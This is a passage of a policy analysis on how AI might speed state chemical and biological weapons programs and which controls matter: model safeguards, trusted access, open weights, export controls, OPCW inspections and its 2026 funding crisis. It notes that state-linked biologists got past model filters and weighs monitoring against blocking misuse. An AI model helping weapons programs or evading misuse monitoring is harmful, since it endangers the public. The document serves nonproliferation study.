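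It is fair to object that *f* isn't fixed, because a program can shorten physical work that AI never touches by reassigning people to it, provided that the work needs more hands and isn't waiting for something to grow, arrive or dry. The difference between output and time also matters to a government. A mature program exploring many new designs would benefit from higher output, whereas a nascent program needs one weapon, so the completion date matters.

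If research took four years of the ten-year program and AI made it 1.41 times faster, which is today's figure for chemistry, the program would finish about 14 months sooner. That estimate is generous because it treats a gain in output as a gain in speed.

### Could robots do the slow work?

Laboratory automation could make *f* larger by letting AI help with physical work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new groups capabilities that only state-sponsored programs used to have. If this is right, the low production and testing figures for the nascent program are already out of date.

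Some AI-driven laboratory automation works. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a system in which AI plans routine cell culture and a two-armed robot performs it, with results comparable to manual work. In the ABC-Bench laboratory check, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model released in April 2025, wrote the robot instructions, so a state would not need a frontier model for this sort of task.

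James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who develops automated research systems, is less impressed by the field's current state. He told Hall that automation covers "mostly some chemistry experiments", that work with animals is much harder, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought automated chemistry lagged behind automated biology, partly for safety reasons. Zou and these experts may have different kinds of chemistry in mind, since a university robot that mixes harmless compounds doesn't need safeguards against what it makes.

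A government could afford laboratory robots that a university can't. But they repeat small experiments, and the late stages of a weapons program involve full-sized equipment and trials of complete weapons. Producing promising laboratory results faster could lengthen the queue for the next stage.

Blekhman describes how Capable, a civilian startup in San Francisco, shortened the whole cycle from design to testing. The company says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. By Blekhman's count, only the design step is AI-related among the six parts of its platform. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control and tests on cells and mice. Capable's speed came largely from bringing these steps together, which a rich state could do with or without a language model.

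AI can speed up the paperwork around the physical stages more easily than the stages themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, where AI could make it easier to find suitable patients by reading their health records. The trial itself would take as long as before, but it may start sooner. Weapons programs have similar delays, such as orders waiting to be processed or test sites that nobody has booked. The paper also argues that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in validation.

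There is less evidence on manufacturing. The surveys and usage studies above cover research, so they cannot show whether AI shortens the move from a laboratory process to a full-sized plant. In a factory that is already running, software can learn from past batches and warn operators when something drifts. The vaccine company described earlier could train such software for its old plant on fifteen years of batch records. Its new plant would have no records, and the old ones might be misleading if the equipment differs. This help is therefore most useful to a mature program and least useful to one starting its first production line.

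### Fewer tests instead of faster ones

AI can also save laboratory time by making some experiments unnecessary. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes using Claude to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early task in drug discovery that used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked. Someone still had to make and test the designs to find out which ones worked, but a laboratory that starts with better designs needs fewer attempts.

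For a program that learns by trial and error, AI could save more time by making some rounds of building and testing unnecessary than by speeding up desk work. Suppose a project needs eight rounds of work, each with three months of redesign at a desk and nine months of building and testing. That takes eight years. If AI halves the desk work, each round takes 10.5 months and the project takes seven years, which saves 12 months. If AI's predictions also make two of the eight rounds unnecessary, the project takes five years and three months, which saves another 21 months.

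It is hard to predict a test's result well enough to skip the test, as both the B61 bomb's engineers and the missile cell in Yemen found. A young program has the most rounds of testing ahead of it and the least data for making such predictions.

### Linked stages and crude weapons

Each figure in the success calculation is the probability that a program passes one stage, given that it passed the earlier ones, and AI can change which programs pass those earlier stages. Without AI, the nascent programs that pass the knowledge stage are the ones with able staff, who are also likely to do well in production. AI lets some weaker teams pass too, by answering questions they could not have answered themselves.

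If these additional teams have half the usual chance of succeeding in production, 0.15 instead of 0.3, the nascent program's overall chance with AI is 2.2% instead of 2.9%. AI then adds about half as much as in the original calculation. Libya is an extreme example of a program whose purchases took it further than its staff could manage.

Links between stages can also increase AI's benefit. Staff who understand a process better may choose a version that is easier to produce or design a more informative test. A good model would then improve the figures for later stages as well as the first. No published trial has followed a team through all the stages, so the size of either effect is unknown.

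The other main objection is that a state may settle for a crude weapon. Bajema and Zarka's experts saw the aims of biological and chemical programs shifting from large-scale battlefield use to smaller, targeted attacks. Such a program might need only a small quantity and skip most of the testing, as Iraq largely did when its leaders wanted weapons at once.

Suppose the nascent program skips testing, and its chance of success in production doubles to 0.6 because it needs so little. Its overall chance of success is then 9.6% without AI and 19.2% with it. This gain of 9.6 points is more than three times the mature program's. The same improvement in knowledge now raises the overall chance by far more because the late stages are less likely to stop the program.

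Part of that increase comes from a lower standard, since the calculation now counts an untested weapon as a success. States have also managed small attacks without AI. The killing of Kim Jong Nam and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal both happened years before ChatGPT existed. AI can add little for a state that can already do this. The objection is strongest for a government that has never made such a weapon, wants only a few, and has scientists who could follow good advice.

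How crude a weapon a government will accept depends on what it wants the weapon for. If it mainly wants to frighten its neighbors, it may never need a reliable weapon, because they can't be sure that it doesn't work. But a government that plans to use the weapon in war has to know that it works, and that takes trials. AI can plan the trials and analyze the results, but it can't replace them.

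## Which controls matter most for each kind of program?

Governments and companies can restrict a weapons program's access to AI, equipment, buildings or people, but a restriction that severely sets back one program may have little effect on another. The invented figures from the success calculation give a first illustration. Losing AI cuts the nascent program's chance of success from 2.9% to 1.4%, and an export ban that halved its chance of getting through production would have the same effect. For the dormant program with an intact plant, losing AI cuts the chance from 23.0% to 11.5%, while demolishing the plant cuts it to 3.8%, even if the program keeps its AI. The mature program loses only 2.9 percentage points without AI, and outsiders can't demolish its plants.

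The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Control | Mature | Dormant | Nascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on closed models | Weak, reaching mainly the outer circle | Weak | Moderate, but only for a few months |
| Withholding open weights | Weak | Moderate if the plant has outlived the staff | Moderate, if every leading developer does it |
| Export controls | Moderate, raising costs | Strong while it rebuilds | Strong, if the main suppliers take part |
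| Inspection and destruction | Weak without the government's consent | Strongest | Weak outside the treaties |
| Civilian work for weapons scientists | Weak while the program is running | Strong for a decade or two | Weak |

### Closed models and trusted access

Safeguards on a closed model include filters that block dangerous requests and staff who look for misuse. Under a trusted-access scheme, the developer checks who users are, where they work and what they want to do, then lifts some filters for those it approves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is available on roughly these terms.

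Developers built the filters mainly to stop beginners, which is why several of the state-linked biologists in Anthropic's report got through. Vetting can also miss a scientist in a mature program, who may have a post at a real institute, publications and a plausible medical purpose. A company that accepts everyone with those credentials will accept some weapons researchers, but rejecting whole countries will mostly exclude people doing ordinary science, which described most of the roughly 35 research efforts Anthropic found at institutions of adversarial states. A company's best option is probably to vet projects as well as people, and to look harder at institutes with military links.

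Vetting should work better against a nascent program because it has fewer credentials to show and more to learn. But a state refused access to closed models can wait for an open-weight model to catch up and then proceed as planned, so the refusal delays it by at most the lag between closed and open models, which is about three months on general tests. The delay could be longer if open-weight models trail further behind in biology, and it would grow if developers stopped releasing their best models openly.

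### Releasing or withholding open weights

A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so withholding weights affects only future models. It also works only if nearly all the leading developers do it. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a weapons program would lose almost nothing if only American companies stopped publishing weights. If only the Chinese companies stopped, the program would have to use American models about three months behind in ability.

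Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can leave sensitive biological data out of training, though a mature program could partly undo this with its own data. They can also offer a model only through their own service for six months before publishing its parameters, which would add six months to the lag and give them time to see what people try to do with it.

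Withholding model weights also hinders people trying to prevent weapons. Inspectors with a secret archive have the same reason as a weapons institute to prefer a model on their own isolated computers. If the OPCW could use only hosted models, it would have to send Syria's documents to a company or read them without AI.

### What a company can see

A company can read what a state-linked scientist asks its hosted model, then block the request, ban the user or tell the authorities. If the scientist runs a downloaded model offline, the developer can't see the requests.

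Stricter controls on a hosted service give a serious program more reason to run a weaker model privately, where outsiders learn less about its work. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the refusal probably left the group with only a few extra days of writing. If the group had switched to a private model, Anthropic would have missed the later work that it did see. Monitoring may therefore be more useful than blocking when experts need only clerical help. This no longer holds once a model can supply ideas the experts lack, because the company will already have helped them by the time it understands what they are doing.

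The company also has trouble interpreting what it sees. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy there, describes how Anthropic tried to assess intent by combining technical signs, such as whether a pathogen could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the user's country, the institution's credibility and any attempt to hide an identity or location. Paxton calls biological tools a near-ideal example of dual-use technology and says their use reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

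Even ambiguous signs are useful when there are few others. Cross and Carus point out that a large military program leaves traces such as special units, training exercises and written doctrine, while biological research looks almost the same as civilian science. Intelligence agencies are therefore poor at detecting small covert programs. An AI company might know something about a nascent program at the research stage that no satellite shows, so outsiders lose the most when such a program moves offline. With a mature program, they have other evidence and would see mainly the outer circle anyway.

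AI companies currently decide for themselves what to publish about misuse. Anthropic issued three threat reports in 2025, but its September 2026 report was the first to document misuse that could support biological weapons development, according to NTI. Google has reported one case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing such a weapon. If other large developers have seen similar activity, they have mostly kept it to themselves or told only governments.

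### Equipment and materials

Export controls apply to the stages of a weapons program where AI helps least. Countries coordinate their chemical and biological export controls mainly through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its more than 40 members agree on lists of chemicals, organisms and dual-use equipment, and each requires its exporters to get licenses to ship anything listed.

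These controls should matter most to a nascent program, which still has to buy nearly everything. But North Korea's procurement networks get most of their dual-use goods from China and Russia, which don't belong to the group, so the right control is weakly enforced in North Korea's case. Closing that gap would probably slow its biological program more than any decision an American AI company could make, but it would require cooperation from China and Russia, and Russia now depends on North Korean shells and missiles.

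A mature program already has its plants and needs spare parts, instruments and replacements. Sanctions pushed Russia's 27th Scientific Center towards other suppliers without stopping its purchases. This helps, because unfamiliar equipment takes extra time and money, but it won't end a program. A dormant program falls between mature and nascent programs. If its factory is gone, it has to buy equipment again. The estimate that Iraq would need two years to make nerve agents was based on Iraq being able to import what it lacked.

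Purchases also leave records, which partly make up for the difficulty of detecting offline model use. A weapons program can consult a private model without anyone noticing, but it still has to order materials from suppliers who keep invoices. In 1995 UN inspectors collected sales records from Iraq's foreign suppliers and found that it had imported far more biological supplies than its hospitals could have used. That July, after four years of denying that it had an offensive biological program, Iraq admitted producing agents.

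### Inspection and destruction

The OPCW can inspect declared sites in countries that have joined the CWC. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have worried about retaliatory requests, or that an inspection would find nothing and appear to clear a country that was cheating. North Korea has not joined the treaty.

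The BWC has no inspection body for any kind of program. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Members spent years negotiating a verification system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defense and commercial secrets. The secrecy objection was self-interested, but the one about catching cheats was serious, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can share much of their equipment. Inspectors would often have to judge a plant's purpose from its staffing, records and spare capacity.

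Inspection has worked best after a government lost a war or fell. Iraq let inspectors in under the terms of its 1991 defeat, and Syria's new authorities invited them. In both cases the program had stopped, which is why inspection suits dormant programs so well. It removes the buildings and materials that would let a successor use good advice, but it can't remove what people remember.

### The OPCW runs short of money

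That work was at risk by late 2026 because the OPCW had run short of money. The United States, its largest contributor, had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year, about a fifth of the budget, according to a September letter from 19 experts, reprinted in Erath's *Time To Fund the OPCW* (2026). The OPCW's independent financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections, an "unprecedented circumstance", and in July they thought this could begin by mid-August. By mid-October, the United States had paid about 20% of its 2026 dues, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

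Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states on 23 November that the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Sputnik's Chinese service put the arrears at about €20 million and quoted her as saying she had ordered all parts of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that operations could stop on 1 January. Deutsch reported that the destruction of munitions in Syria might have to pause.

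If $17 million was the whole American bill and nothing more has arrived since October, the United States accounts for roughly three-fifths of the shortfall, and other members owe the rest. The funding problem extends beyond the OPCW. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department had identified as directly advancing American national security.

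Germany has given an extra €1.4 million for Syria (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*) and Spain €300,000 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*), together less than a tenth of the missing sum. A year earlier, South Korea had welcomed the fact that the proposed budget included the OPCW's special fund for Syria for the first time (Republic of Korea, 2025, *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*). Including the fund in the budget looked like a firmer commitment than occasional donations, but it doesn't help much if members don't pay.

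A pause in finding and destroying weapons would do the most harm in dormant programs. By late September, Syria had destroyed just over half of the weapons found there in May, according to the experts' letter, and teams were still searching for more. Delay leaves the remaining weapons where somebody could take them, as the missing cylinders near Aleppo showed, and gives former staff more time to leave the country, forget details or die. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the halt in American funding puts the search for these weapons and their destruction at risk. Koblentz also wrote the September letter, so the two sources are not independent, but the OPCW's own accountants gave much the same warning.

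Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that in March a regional conflict had put OPCW inspectors' visits on hold, while teams went on interviewing people and reviewing documents. AI could make such a period more productive by indexing those documents better, but an index can only help inspectors decide where to look. Somebody then has to drive to the site, take samples and supervise the destruction. Verification also has slow physical steps, and in this case a lack of money is making them slower.

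The pause would affect Russia and North Korea less. The OPCW has no access to North Korea and little prospect of entering an undeclared site in Russia, but it does provide evidence of use. The experts' letter mentions almost 14,000 reported chemical incidents in Ukraine since 2022, and fewer laboratory-confirmed cases would make it easier for Russia to keep denying use. The pause would therefore affect the political consequences of using chemical weapons more than Russia's ability to make them.

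### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) because they feared a Soviet "brain drain". The center opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to work on civilian projects, usually part time and at their existing institutes, often with foreign partners. By 2010 it had committed roughly $800 million to projects involving some 70,000 people. Russia announced that year that it would withdraw, and left in 2015. The center now operates from Kazakhstan.

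The best evidence that such grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But what scientists told an interviewer may differ from what they would do if offered a job there, and those who win foreign grants may have better prospects to begin with.

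Auditors rated a similar program at the US Department of Energy less favorably. In 2007 the GAO examined 97 of its projects, which had paid about 6,450 people, and found that more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. Some were too young to have worked in the Soviet program. The grants may have helped Russian science, but the department could not count all those people as weapons scientists it had kept from helping other weapons programs.

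Neither result shows how many scientists would have gone abroad without the money. If the State Department is right about Russia's own program, the center did not end it. Part-time grants may even have backfired, since they helped keep open institutes that the government might later use again. The grants also brought foreign colleagues into places that had been closed to them for decades, but that access largely ended when Russia withdrew. The government of a country with a mature program decides whether its scientists may take part, so this control works only while that government allows it.

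In a dormant program, nobody is competing for the scientists' loyalty, at least at first. AI strengthens the case for paying these scientists, because a model working from an old archive is much more useful when a veteran of the program can correct it. If models ever replaced the veterans entirely, the money would be better spent on guarding the archive.

A jobs program for weapons specialists would be more complicated in Syria than it was in Russia, because Syria's authorities want to prosecute those who took part in chemical attacks while persuading others to explain what the weapons program did. A specialist who expects to be arrested will stay hidden, and a jobs program that accepted everyone would reward some of the people responsible for the Ghouta attack. Clear rules about who faces charges would probably do more than higher salaries to bring useful witnesses forward. North Korea's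 scientists can't accept a foreign grant without their government's permission, and sanctions would bar most such cooperation.

### Does intent matter more than capability?

All these controls limit what a state can do, but Cross and Carus think its intentions matter more. They point to the weapons' limited military use and unusual stigma, and argue that recent science has not significantly changed either. On their account, diplomatic pressure or a change of government can matter more than a new tool, and there is little reason to expect advances in biology or AI to start an arms race.

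Their history supports much of this, since programs became rarer after the 1970s even as biology advanced enormously. But several programs, including the British, Canadian, Japanese and American ones, began partly because influential scientists urged governments to start them. These advisers saw that biological agents could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas about what the weapons would be for, and some programs looked for a military purpose afterwards. In those cases technical possibility helped create the intent, and an enthusiastic adviser with an impressive AI demonstration could do the same today. Cross and Carus concede that capabilities, even potential ones, can shape intent.

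NTI suggests another way AI could influence a state's intent to pursue weapons, even if it doesn't help make them. American politicians and company leaders talk about keeping an advantage in AI and locking China out of the technology, while some warn that it could end humanity. Paxton argues that Chinese leaders might see this exclusion as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington gives. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one dispute into another. China might then reassess American intentions on biological weapons and prepare accordingly, and the United States would have reason to do the same.

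Paxton offers this as a possibility and cites no sign that China has changed its mind. Cross and Carus doubt that past programs were mainly reactions to a rival. They think poor intelligence about Germany served to justify an American program that its supporters already wanted. The late Soviet program fits Paxton's argument better. Kanatjan Alibekov, the former director at Stepnogorsk, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind after touring the old American sites in December 1991, and soon left the program. His visit suggests that inspections can weaken the motive for a program as well as expose the program itself, though one visit can't prove a general rule.

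If Paxton is right, restricting AI has a drawback that its supporters seldom consider. A trusted-access scheme that excludes every Chinese laboratory may keep help from a few weapons researchers but also convince many Chinese officials that the United States is planning something. The two governments could reduce that suspicion by explaining how they test models for biological risks and which restrictions apply to their own scientists.

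None of this makes capability irrelevant, because governments weigh what they want against what it costs. Suppose a state goes ahead with a program if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *S*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value it puts on having the weapon, *C* the program's cost, *q* the chance of exposure and *S* the damage exposure would do. Take *V* as 100 and the right-hand side as 15, both invented, and use the earlier chances of success. The nascent program is not worth starting with or without AI (2.9 or 1.4 against 15). The mature one is worth continuing either way. Only the dormant program changes sides, from 11.5 without AI to 23.0 with it. If *V* is 10, as it might be for a government that shares Cross and Carus's view of the weapons, none of the programs is worth having and AI changes no decision.

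A state's intent decides most cases, and its capability is decisive only in close ones. AI could lower the program's cost, *C*, by saving labor. A private model could also lower the chance of detection, *q*, if it replaced foreign advisers whom someone might notice. Inspections and export records raise that chance again.

Speed also matters because a government's intentions can change with an election, a coup or a crisis, as Iraq's did in August 1990. A government that needs ten years to build a weapon may lose interest or power before it finishes. Cutting that to two years could let it finish even if its interest is brief.
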